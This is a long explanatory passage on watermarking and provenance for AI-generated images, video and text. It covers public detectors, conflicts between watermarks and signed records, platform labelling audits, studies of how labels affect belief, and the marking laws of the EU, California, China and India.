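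To use the public checker, people have to sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. There is a daily limit, and Google bans bulk checking by software. It deletes each upload but keeps a fingerprint of it for 24 hours. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, complains that the sign-in requirement shuts out anyone without a big technology company's account. The complaint is fair, but allowing unlimited anonymous checks would help attackers, and Gowal and colleagues list query limits among their defences. OpenAI restricts its developer service for a similar reason and keeps its text checker to approved organisations.

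In May 2026, Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* reported that over 100 billion images and videos had been marked and that people had used the check in Gemini 50 million times. By October the number of marked items had passed 180 billion, and Gemini, Search and Chrome together were handling more than a million checks a day. Roughly half a billion items were therefore being marked each day, or several hundred for every check. Most marked pictures are probably harmless and need no checking, but viewers who see a fake are protected only if they, or somebody before them, think to check it.

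Fact-checkers at Lead Stories (2026) found that the Gemini chatbot confused the results of different checks within the same conversation. Google told them on 16 July that it had fixed the fault, and their tests seemed to confirm this. Checking through a chatbot is convenient because people already use one, but the chatbot can misreport the detector's result.

The largest gap is in coverage. When the portal opened to the public in October 2026, it could detect marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, and Google promised to add Apple soon. The list left out the voice company ElevenLabs, which Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, had named as a partner in July. Simons reports that Gemini could detect only marks from Google's AI, so someone who checked a ChatGPT picture there could get a negative answer and then a positive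 one from the portal.

Other companies use other marks, and Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, each have a checker for their own tools. A journalist with a picture of unknown origin may have to try Google's portal, Meta's checker and TikTok's in turn, and would still miss anything from an open model that adds no mark. Google also sells businesses a detection service that it says covers content from its own and other popular models. Nvidia offers newsrooms a forensic detector that needs no watermark, but it works only on video, and EBU Spotlight had mixed results with the demo version.

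OpenAI's adoption of SynthID therefore matters mostly because it leaves one fewer mark to look for. Each additional partner makes a negative result from the portal slightly more informative. Each one also gives Google, which controls the portal, more power over what the public can find out about its competitors' pictures.

### When the record and the watermark disagree

An image's watermark and its signed record can also contradict each other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 pictures with an open image generator and added one of Meta's invisible watermarks to each. They then made two signed versions of every picture, one with a record that named the AI generator and one with a record that mentioned only editing in a photo program. Both records were cryptographically valid.

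The researchers submitted one of the pictures to the public Content Credentials website, which did not check for the watermark. The site showed the picture as AI-generated when it carried the honest record and as edited by a human when it carried the false one. The only warning was that the site did not recognise the researchers' certificate, and a certificate from a trusted authority would have removed that warning.

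This can happen without intent to deceive. An editing program is supposed to keep the earlier records in a file, but if a screenshot has already removed them, the program signs a new record that begins with the edit. Nemecek and colleagues note that the C2PA standard does not require the program to look for a watermark first.

Their remedy is to check both layers and compare them. If only one signal is present, the checker reports that one. If both are present, it flags the picture when the watermark indicates AI generation but the record does not disclose it. The researchers tried this on 3,500 pictures, including some that they had compressed, cropped slightly or put through a simulated screenshot before signing, and the checker sorted every one correctly. The detector recovered at least 90 percent of the watermark's bits from every marked picture, above its threshold of 75 percent, while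 unmarked pictures scored around 50 percent, as they would by chance.

The perfect score came from easier conditions than a real checker would face. The researchers added both signals themselves and knew which watermark to look for, whereas a real checker would need access to every company's detector. They also never tested a genuine photograph with a valid record and no watermark, the case where a false alarm would hurt a photographer like Dible. The check also fails if the watermark is lost, because nothing then contradicts the false record. Nemecek and colleagues consider this outcome arguably more dangerous than an open contradiction.

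They call a picture with conflicting signals an "authenticated fake", which assumes that the watermark is right, but it may not be. A photographer who uses an AI tool to remove a lamp post from a real picture could end up with an AI watermark and a record that describes only editing. An attacker could also forge a watermark on a real photograph to discredit it, and the accurate camera record would then look false. A conflict is a good reason to ask for the original file, but it doesn't show which signal to believe.

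Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that editing programs look for watermarks before they sign anything. That would prevent most accidental conflicts, but companies would have to open their detectors to software makers much more widely than they do now.

OpenAI's checker, which appeared two months after their paper, does examine both layers. Its documentation implies that, for a ChatGPT picture with a misleading record from a photo editor, the checker would report the watermark as detected and the OpenAI record as not detected, and would name the editor's maker as the issuer of a trusted record. The documentation describes no warning that the watermark and the editor's record conflict, so users would have to work that out themselves.

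## AI labels on social media and what they do for viewers

A label on a post reaches everyone who scrolls past, while a checker helps only people who suspect a picture and upload it. In May 2024 Meta began adding the words "Made with AI" to posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads when its systems found a sign of AI in the file or the person posting declared that AI was used. Within weeks, photographers found the label on real photographs.

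### What triggered Meta's label

Peter Yan made one of the early complaints, about a photo of Mount Fuji that got the "Made with AI" label and later lost it. He acknowledged using a generative AI tool on the picture. According to PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024), a reporter then used Photoshop's Generative Fill to remove a tiny speck from a photograph and uploaded it, and that photograph got the label too.

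Instagram would say only that it relied on "industry-standard indicators" for its AI labels, so PetaPixel uploaded a range of pictures to work out what those indicators were. It published the results in *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024).

| What PetaPixel uploaded in June 2024 | Label |
|---|---|
| Film photograph with a speck removed by Generative Fill | Yes |
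| Photograph widened with Generative Expand | Yes |
| Photograph retouched with Content-Aware Fill | No |
| Photograph with a lamppost removed by Lightroom's Generative Remove | No |
| Photograph edited with Sky Replacement or AI noise reduction | No |
| Picture generated by DALL·E, Adobe Firefly or Meta's own tool | Yes |
| Screenshot of the picture from Meta's tool, with its visible watermark | No |
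| Picture from the online version of Stable Diffusion | No |

The metadata explains most of this. Generative Fill added a C2PA record to the file, naming Adobe Firefly as the software and giving a "digital source type", a term from IPTC's vocabulary for how a picture was made. Generative Remove, which Adobe was still testing, used the same Firefly technology but added no C2PA record. The label therefore seems to have depended on whether a program had written a certain kind of metadata, not on how much AI had changed the picture.

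According to IPTC, Meta had said it would label images from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock as those companies added metadata to their tools' output. That plan is sensible for tools that only generate images, but Adobe's tools also retouch them, and Meta put the same "Made with AI" label on both kinds of output. Andy Parsons, who runs the Content Authenticity Initiative at Adobe, told PetaPixel that platforms should use that label only on wholly generated images and should let viewers open the full record for edited ones. Adobe has an interest in this because the label was embarrassing its customers, but Parsons was right that the record contained more detail than Meta was showing.

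In Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta acknowledged that even minor edits had triggered its AI label, which surprised many creators. Meta first changed the wording, renaming the label "AI info" in July 2024. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) objected that the same pictures were still being labeled.

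In September Meta also changed where the label appears. Its help page now says that a post gets a visible "AI info" label if its metadata shows AI created the content. If the metadata shows only that AI modified the content, viewers have to open the post's menu to find out. The change gave photographers most of what they wanted, but it made AI face swaps harder for viewers to identify, because those are also modifications.

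Until 2 December 2026, Meta required people to label realistic AI-made video and audio, but not images. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta now requires a label on realistic AI-made images too, and stops recommending posts that lack a required label. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule also lose recommendations. Cartoons and minimally edited photographs are exempt. *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that Instagram has also begun to warn people before they post if their file contains a sign of AI, which should help some photographers who did not know it was there.

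A wrong detection now does more harm than it did in 2024, because it limits who sees the picture. Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects that wider enforcement could bring more false positives. Somebody in Dible's position, whose real photograph Instagram has mistaken for AI, can ask for a review or declare that AI made the picture. Either restores the post's eligibility. If reviews are slow, some photographers will presumably declare that their real photographs were made by AI.

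### Audits of the platforms

The early complaints were about labels that should not have been there. Audits since then have mostly found labels missing.

In October 2025 reporters generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) found that all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was "Altered or synthetic content", and viewers had to click on the description to see this. The test used only one video, but a second Sora clip would probably have lost its credentials too, because a site's software determines whether it keeps metadata. TikTok and LinkedIn had promised to use Content Credentials to label AI video, whereas Meta and Pinterest had promised only to label images.

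Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger test that month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool, and Google and Meta regularly missed content made with their own tools. The companies that replied did not dispute the findings. Parsons offered a partial explanation, which is that many platforms use C2PA data internally without showing it to users.

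Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Indicator found that every platform except Instagram had improved since October, although some of the change may come from using different test files.

The 67 percent score reflects how many companies' output each platform recognised, not its accuracy. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognised Meta's and OpenAI's images but none of Google's. Another mix of tools would have produced quite different scores.

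IPTC attributes the missing labels to where each company writes its notice. Google and OpenAI put the digital source type inside a C2PA record, but they use different versions of the standard. Meta puts the same term in ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn reads C2PA records and ignores the ordinary field, while Instagram seems to do the reverse. Pinterest reads both but cannot handle Google's more complex records. IPTC recommends that AI tools write the notice in both places, which would take little effort. The failure is odd because Google, Meta and OpenAI all sit on the steering committee of the coalition that wrote the C2PA standard. Instagram may also have stopped reading C2PA records, since it labelled a DALL·E image in PetaPixel's 2024 tests, when OpenAI was already writing its notice inside C2PA.

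These audits tested the easy case, in which people post files straight from well-known tools and don't try to hide that they are AI-generated. Someone trying to deceive viewers would at least take a screenshot, which PetaPixel found was enough to avoid Meta's label. The testers also posted no genuine photographs, so the audits give no false positive rate. Photographers' complaints show that genuine photographs are sometimes labeled as AI, but not how often.

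A viewer who doubts an unlabelled post can try the AI companies' own detectors, but these are often unavailable or unreliable. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one.

### How many people look

Meta has published one set of figures on how people use its AI labels. *Labeling AI Content* counts a "label view" each time an app displays the label and a "label action" each time somebody clicks it or does something similar. In 29 days of October 2024, Instagram recorded over a trillion views and over 60 million actions, or roughly one action for every 17,000 views. The rate was about one in 15,000 on Facebook and about one in 300 on Threads, a much smaller service.

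Meta describes this as notable engagement. A low click rate does not in itself mean the label has failed, because a viewer can read it without clicking. But the label "AI info" does not make clear that AI made the picture, and a viewer who wants to know more has to click. For edited pictures, the information is available only through the menu, and hardly anyone will look for it there if so few people tap a visible label.

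### What labels do to belief

People seem to understand labels when they notice them. Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake, according to The Washington Post. Whether this information changes what people believe is less clear and appears to depend on the kind of content.

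In the best-known study of AI labels on written arguments, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

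*People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them. The effect was about a third the size of the effect of labelling a headline "false". It appeared whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it. The second experiment examined why, and found that people took the label to mean that AI had written the whole headline with no human supervision.

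The two studies can be reconciled. A reader can judge an argument for paying student athletes on its merits, whoever wrote it, but usually can't check what a headline reports, so trust in the source matters more. Neither experiment tested realistic photographs or videos, but by that reasoning a label should matter most there, because the viewer's only reason to believe the event happened may be that a camera seems to have recorded it.

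Altay and Gilardi's result offers little reassurance to viewers who want to avoid deception, because they need labels that lower belief in false content without lowering belief in true content. A label that lowers both by the same amount makes people more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart. General warnings have a similar problem. In two online survey experiments, informing voters about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve real videos as well as manipulated ones, and did not help them identify the fakes.

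Labels may also raise trust in content without them. The clearest evidence comes from fact-checking. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) put warnings on some false headlines and showed them alongside headlines without warnings. In the first study, with 5,271 participants, people who saw this mix rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than a control group did. The control group saw no warnings. A second study found the same effect on people's willingness to share headlines. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, because a missing mark no longer suggested that somebody had checked and approved the headline.

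AI labels may work the same way, though that is a guess, and the audits show how little basis viewers would have for trusting unlabelled pictures. If one in five realistic pictures on a platform is AI-made and no real photograph is labelled, then labelling 14 percent of the AI-made pictures, the rate Indicator measured on Instagram, means that about 18 percent of unlabelled pictures are AI-made. At LinkedIn's 67 percent, the share falls to about 8 percent. Better labelling would make unlabelled pictures more trustworthy on average, but it would also increase the reward for getting a fake past the system. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist whom IPTC quotes, warns that inconsistent labelling may have unexpected consequences for online trust.

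### AI-made and misleading

Meta's AI label grew out of a case that did not involve AI. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, looped to suggest that he had touched her inappropriately. Meta left it up because its manipulated media policy covered only AI. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the clip did not break the policy and recommended that Meta label AI-altered media that could mislead people instead of removing it. The label Meta introduced would not have applied to the Biden clip, but Meta did apply it to a beach photograph with a speck of dust removed.

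"Made with AI" describes how somebody produced a picture. Software can apply this label automatically by reading metadata, which is how Instagram came to show labels on over 330 million pieces of content in 29 days. "This may mislead you" is a judgment about the effect on viewers, and somebody has to look at the post to make it, because the effect depends on the caption, the context and what people are likely to conclude. Platforms have good practical reasons to prefer labels about how a picture was made, but a viewer worried about deception mostly wants to know whether it may mislead them.

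Google makes a similar point in a Partnership on AI case study, *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*. It recommends prominent labels where deceptive content could do serious harm, and warns that labels saying only whether content was made or edited with AI can sometimes make it harder for people to judge what is trustworthy. Meta's December 2026 rule is a compromise that still covers only AI-made content but uses realism as a rough substitute for the risk of deception. That rule would not cover the Biden clip either.

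In *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, Germani and Spitale (2026) start from the premise that an invisible watermark records only which model the content came from. They object to people treating the model's involvement as a fact about authorship or honesty.

On authorship, they argue that people who work with AI tools choose, rewrite and take responsibility for the result, and that a watermark cannot measure any of this. They give the example of an artist who generates a first concept with an image model, then paints over prints of it and combines pieces by hand. If the watermark survives, a platform may label the finished work "AI-generated" and ignore the painting. If it doesn't, the work passes as entirely human. In a newsroom that uses AI to transcribe interviews, summarise documents and suggest headlines, it isn't clear which part of the work the label would describe. They also discuss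 *Hypnocracy*, a book that the Italian writer Andrea Colamedici published under an invented name before revealing that he had written it with ChatGPT and Claude. Colamedici said it was impossible to separate his own sentences from theirs.

Germani and Spitale point out that disinformation is defined by the intention to deceive. People can invent harmful lies without AI, and they can use AI to make animations that explain medical data accurately. If viewers come to distrust content labeled "AI-generated", health educators and other honest users have a reason to avoid useful tools, and lies made without AI seem more credible by comparison.

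Germani and Spitale respond to two arguments for labels. The first is that labels deter deception. They reply that labels may deter careless deceivers, but also stigmatize legitimate work and create false confidence in unmarked content. The second is that the public wants to know, to which they reply that people want to know what kind of involvement AI had, whether a quotation is real and whether a human checked the claims. A short written note, like those academics already add to papers, can provide this information. Germani and Spitale used AI to help draft their own paper and disclose this in it.

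Most of this is persuasive for essays, illustrations and research papers, but less so for the realistic images that started the argument. If a video appears to show a bombing, the main question is whether the camera was there, and knowing that a model generated the video answers it. Being AI-generated is still not the same as being deceptive, but in such a case the two overlap enough to make a label worth having. A written note depends on an honest author, and the person who fabricated the bombing will not write one. Germani and Spitale would rely on information literacy for that case, teaching people to recognise manipulative rhetoric and weigh evidence. But a ten-second clip contains little rhetoric, and they expect that people will soon be unable to tell AI-made video from real footage by looking.

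They also accept that written notes cannot scale to billions of posts, and that watermarks are useful against bots and spam, where no human is creating anything. So they object less to marking AI content than to putting a visible label on an individual work.

### Marking content in order to count it

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* accepts much of the case against judging single items but still argues for marking AI content. It compares watermarks to wastewater testing, which epidemiologists use to measure how far a disease has spread in a town without identifying who has it. If the main AI providers mark everything their systems produce, platforms and researchers can estimate how much of the music, video or writing in circulation is AI-made, and track how that affects artists or scientific publishing.

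Detector errors matter much less for estimating the share of marked posts on a platform than for labeling individual posts. Suppose 5 percent of posts are marked, and a detector catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It will flag 4.95 percent of all posts, and about a fifth of those flags will be wrong, which is far too many to justify labeling every flagged post "AI-generated". But a researcher who knows the detection rate and the false positive rate can still calculate the share of marked posts. Subtracting the false positive rate from the share of flagged posts gives 3.95 percent, and dividing that by the difference between the two rates, 79 percent, gives 5 percent.

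The estimate depends on the 80 percent figure, which falls when people crop, compress or rewrite what they post. It also leaves out content from models that add no mark, so it gives only a minimum for the amount of AI content. It is useful to researchers, regulators and platforms. An individual viewer learns nothing about the post in front of them, and a photographer runs no risk of a public accusation.

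## Marking laws in the European Union, California and China

Labels, public checkers and estimates of how much content is AI-made depend on AI companies marking what their tools produce, and until recently marking was optional for most companies. China made marks compulsory in September 2025, and the European Union and California followed in August 2026. Lawmakers in all three places mainly had viewers in mind, so they required marks by default instead of leaving the choice to users. Their laws differ more on how much a mark may reveal about the tool's user.

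### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Two parts of Article 50 of the EU AI Act concern provenance. A provider, the company that supplies an AI system, must put a machine-readable mark on the audio, images, video and text that the system generates, and give people a way to detect the mark. A deployer, a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally, must visibly disclose deepfakes and some kinds of published text.

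According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the obligations are meant to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation and fraud, and to protect trust in information. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved the text on 20 July, only thirteen days before the obligations began to apply, and postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

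Providers need not mark the results of standard editing, or of edits that don't substantially change the content. The European Commission's guidelines give examples such as removing dust spots, correcting colours slightly and filling in pixels to change a picture's proportions. In 2024, Meta put its "Made with AI" label on photographs with similar edits. But adding, replacing or removing people or objects requires a mark if it changes the picture's meaning. A tool that deletes a lamp post from Dible's flamingo photograph would probably not have to mark the result, but one that adds a third flamingo probably would.

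The duty covers finished AI systems, including open-source ones, but not models that a company releases on their own. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), the first draft of the code of practice that accompanies Article 50 would have put firm duties on signatories that supply models, but the final version only encourages them to add marks. The change follows the wording of the Act. It also means that when someone downloads an open model and runs it at home, the output may carry no mark.

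### Why the Code requires two marks

Article 50 requires marking and detection to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible, but does not prescribe a technique. The technical detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues), which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Its main drafters were six independent experts appointed by the Commission. The code explains what each requirement means and how a company can show that it has met it. The table summarises the definitions.

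| Requirement | Meaning | How a company shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | People can get a detection result and understand it | An assessment with users, with no numerical measure |
| Reliable | The detector tells marked content from other content when nobody has altered it | Error rates on content of varied length, size and subject |
| Robust | Detection still works after ordinary processing and deliberate attacks | The same error rates after screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, printing and scanning, and attempts to remove or copy the mark |
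| Interoperable | People can detect marks from different companies, whichever technique each one uses | Open standards for metadata now, and a shared way to find the right watermark detector by 2 February 2027 |

No single technique meets all four requirements for images, audio or video. Signed metadata is the most interoperable but the least robust, and a watermark is usually the reverse. The Code therefore applies the requirements to a company's techniques together.

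Signatories must attach digitally signed metadata to images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs, and embed an invisible watermark in them. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, needs only the watermark because it has nowhere to put metadata. The watermark is required from 200 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 150 English words, because detectors often cannot find a mark in shorter text with even basic reliability. One mark is also enough for a product such as a car's navigation system, provided its output cannot leave the product. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, as the duties took effect, Anthropic published its plan for marking text from its Claude models.

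Fingerprinting and logging are optional, and neither is enough without the other layers. Forensic detection is also optional, because the drafters did not consider it mature enough to meet the legal requirements. The errors NewsGuard found in leading detectors suggest the drafters were right.

A company may replace the two layers with a single technique if it can prove that the technique works at least as well. This would be hard to prove today because no recognised benchmark exists and companies test their marks against their own standards.

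The Code also sets no maximum error rate. It requires "low error rates" but leaves the figure to companies, which could reasonably describe either 0.1 percent or 1 percent as a low false positive rate. On the platform from earlier that checks a million pictures, 10,000 of them marked, the higher rate would raise false flags from 990 to 9,900, which is more than the number of marked pictures the detector catches. The false positive rate is probably the most important number in the scheme for a photographer.

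### Who can check

Signatories must offer their detectors free of charge, and must open them to the general public if the public may come across the content. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, if its detector is expensive to run. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups always get unlimited free use. Google bans bulk checking on its public portal, so it presumably needs another way to give these groups unlimited use.

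Each result must indicate, where feasible, whether it rests on metadata, a watermark or another method, which helps when the signals disagree. Users can also download the result as a signed file that contains a hash of the content and the time of the check. A newsroom could use this file to prove what a detector returned even if the operator later changed the software. The operator must delete uploads as soon as the check is finished, although it may briefly keep minimal data to prevent abuse. Google keeps a fingerprint for 24 hours, which would have to fall under that exception.

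Article 50 requires the information to reach people no later than their first exposure to the content. For hidden marks, the European Commission interprets this as the moment when somebody opens the detector to check an item. This interpretation is generous to providers, because a person who scrolls past a fake without suspecting it has been exposed to it in any ordinary sense but learns nothing from the mark.

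By February 2027, journalists should no longer have to try one company's detector after another. Bontcheva and colleagues let companies choose a standard way for software to query every detector, a detector that several companies share, a public "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use, or another solution that works comparably well. The signpost will probably be easy to remove because everyone can read it, but removing it should leave the main watermark intact, so someone checking the content could still try each detector.

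The Commission wants people eventually to be able to run standard detectors on their own devices, so that they can check a private picture without uploading it. This would benefit viewers and make outsiders less dependent on what the operator tells them. It would also give attackers the full detector, which Google's researchers want to keep from them. The two aims seem hard to reconcile without a new kind of watermark.

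Text detectors are the exception to public access, because text watermarks are less reliable. A company may restrict these detectors to verified experts until the technology improves, which protects writers from amateurs who misread a weak result. But educational institutions count as experts while individual students have no right to access, so a student whose university accuses them based on a watermark might be unable to repeat the check.

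### What a European mark may reveal about its user

The compulsory metadata records only whether AI generated or altered the content. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to add the names of the system and its provider, the time, and the kind of edit, but to leave out anything sensitive about the user. They recommend a separate field for any personal information a user asks to include.

The European Commission is stricter. It reads the provider's duty as covering how content was made, not who made it, and concludes that companies should not process information about the creator for marking and detection. The SynthID variant with a 136-bit payload has enough room for an account number, but a provider that included one to comply with Article 50 would go against this advice. The provider might justify the number on other grounds, such as investigating abuse, but would then need a separate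 basis in data protection law.

The Code applies the same caution to logs. A company that keeps a log of its system's output must let users see its logging policy and control what it stores and for how long. The Code creates no general duty to keep people's prompts. Viewers lose very little from these limits, but the person behind a malicious deepfake is harder to trace because the mark identifies only the company.

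### The deployer's label

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission includes things that could plausibly exist, and intent to deceive is irrelevant. An AI picture of flamingos on a San Diego beach could therefore be a deepfake, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, a Commission example, is not.

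Viewers must be able to notice the label without clicking anything. On Instagram, they have to open a menu to find out that AI modified a picture, so a business that posts a deepfake made by modifying a real photograph could not rely on Meta's label alone. Signatories to the Code can use a free EU icon, the letters "AI" with "generated" or "modified" beside them if appropriate. In user tests across several countries, the icon did significantly better with one of these words than without. Audio needs a short spoken disclaimer.

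The duty is lighter for art, satire and fiction. The creator still has to disclose the deepfake, but can do so in a place that doesn't spoil the work, for instance in the credits of a film, on an exhibition leaflet or next to a video. The work's artistic nature has to be evident, so a news report or a teleshopping video doesn't qualify.

AI-generated text needs a label only if somebody publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Even then, the publisher can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must at least check the facts, and correcting the spelling isn't enough. This exception partly answers Germani and Spitale's objection to labels, because a newsroom that uses AI to summarise documents can publish the article under its own responsibility without calling it AI-made. The provider's watermark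 may still be in the text, so an outsider with access to a detector could find it.

The largest gap is private use. People who make deepfakes in a purely personal capacity and share them on social media do not have to label them, and the Commission gives this as an example of exempt use. Their files should still contain the provider's hidden marks. Social networks that only distribute the file are not deployers either, and the Commission only encourages them to keep the marks.

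A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent labels on deceptive media as one way to do so. Slaughter and May point out that it is unclear whether the platform or the AI provider would be liable if somebody strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it. Judging by the audits so far, it is optimistic to rely on platforms to pass marks on to viewers.

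Article 50 is also not meant to identify lies. Bontcheva and colleagues write that the deployer's label shows AI's role in making the content, not how trustworthy the content is. The Biden clip that led Meta to rethink its policy would need no label under Article 50, because nobody used AI to make it.

### Signatories and enforcement

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add marks and detectors. The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, it is whichever is lower.

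Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept it as an adequate way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to show regulators that its own approach is adequate, and may get more requests for information. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories at the end of July and 266 on 18 November. Of the 266, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. Signatories to the provider section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, xAI and ElevenLabs were not on the November list, though Article 50 still applies to any system they offer in the EU.

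Enforcement has barely started. Poland's AI office began work on 28 October and was the first national enforcement body any member state had finished setting up, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report. It can inspect companies, order them to stop using a system and impose fines. But the Commission's own AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so its approach to enforcement will matter more than Poland's for most of the marks that viewers encounter. Anyone may file a complaint with the authorities, including a viewer or photographer harmed by a missing mark.

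### California

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, is narrower. It applies to providers with more than a million monthly users, and its marking duties cover images, video and audio but not text. According to the California Senate's *Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*, providers must put a hidden mark in this content, offer users the option of a visible one, and supply a free detector. The law doesn't require anyone to display a label, so a Californian who wants to know whether a picture is AI-made generally has to check for themselves.

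California's hidden mark must contain more information than the European one. TechInformed reported when the Act took effect in August 2026 that, where technically feasible and reasonable, the mark must identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation, and include a unique identifier. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where possible. A provider's detector need only recognise that provider's own output, and unlike the European rules, the Act does not require detectors to work together.

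California protects users mainly by limiting what the detector shows. The California Legislature defined "personal provenance data" as provenance data that contains personal information, or device, system or service information that someone could reasonably link to a particular user. The detector must withhold this data, and the provider may not keep any that it finds in files people submit for checking. These rules protect users less from the provider than from strangers. If the provider's records connect the unique identifier to an account, the company can tell who made the picture, and a court could perhaps order it to reveal the name. The Commission's guidelines, by contrast, discourage European providers from processing identifying information for marking at all.

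The legislature amended the Act in October 2025 through AB 853. The amendment postponed the start from January to 2 August 2026, the day the European duties began, and extended the Act to companies that Article 50 does not cover. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, let users inspect it, and not knowingly strip it. If platforms comply, this would address the problem The Washington Post found when eight platforms removed the credentials from its test video. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, adds that sites hosting AI systems may not distribute systems that lack the required marks, and that each violation can carry a $5,000 penalty. The hosting rule partly covers open models, but it can't stop people from switching off a model's marks after they download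 it.

From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras and phones must let users record provenance data in what they capture, and must turn this on by default. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) predicts that the whole scheme will allow "large-scale classification of content as either authentic or artificial". That is too optimistic, because an AI tool may have changed only a corner of a real photograph, and millions of older cameras will keep producing pictures without provenance data.

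Legislators proposed further changes in 2026. SB 1000, as the California Assembly analysed it, would have extended the Act to all generative AI systems and removed the category of personal provenance data. It would have redefined provenance data as information about where content came from and how people modified it, in a standard format. The new definition might have allowed for a creator's name, but the bill would also have removed the term on which the Act's privacy rules depend. AB 2713 would have revised the platforms' duties and expressly limited them to data that complies with a widely adopted standard.

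### China and India

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, give viewers the most visible help. Providers must add a visible or audible label to many kinds of realistic AI-made text, images, audio and video, as well as a hidden one. The hidden label goes in the file's metadata and contains a statement that the content is AI-made, the provider's name or code, and a content number. The measures encourage but do not require watermarks.

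Platforms must check posts for this metadata. They label a post as AI-made if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-made if the metadata is missing but the uploader declares that AI made the content, and as suspected AI content if neither is present but the platform finds other traces of AI. The platform then adds its own name or code and another content number to the metadata. The graded wording is better than a single "AI" label because it gives viewers some idea of how strong the evidence is, though this may not reassure a photographer whose real picture is labeled as suspected AI content.

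Users in China can ask a provider for a version without the visible label. The provider may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep a log of who received it for at least six months. The country's 2023 rules on synthetic media already require providers to verify users' real identities, so the mark need not contain a name for the authorities to trace a post. They can use the provider code to find the company, and the content number or the log to look for the account. The system gives viewers a label, but it also helps the state find people who use AI to make content it objects to, which may include political satire as well as fraud. A dissident has more to fear from this metadata than from a European mark, even though both may look equally anonymous to a viewer.

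India's amended IT rules, in force since February 2026, similarly require prominent labels on synthetic media and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social media companies must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and verify the answer.

### What the laws leave out for creators

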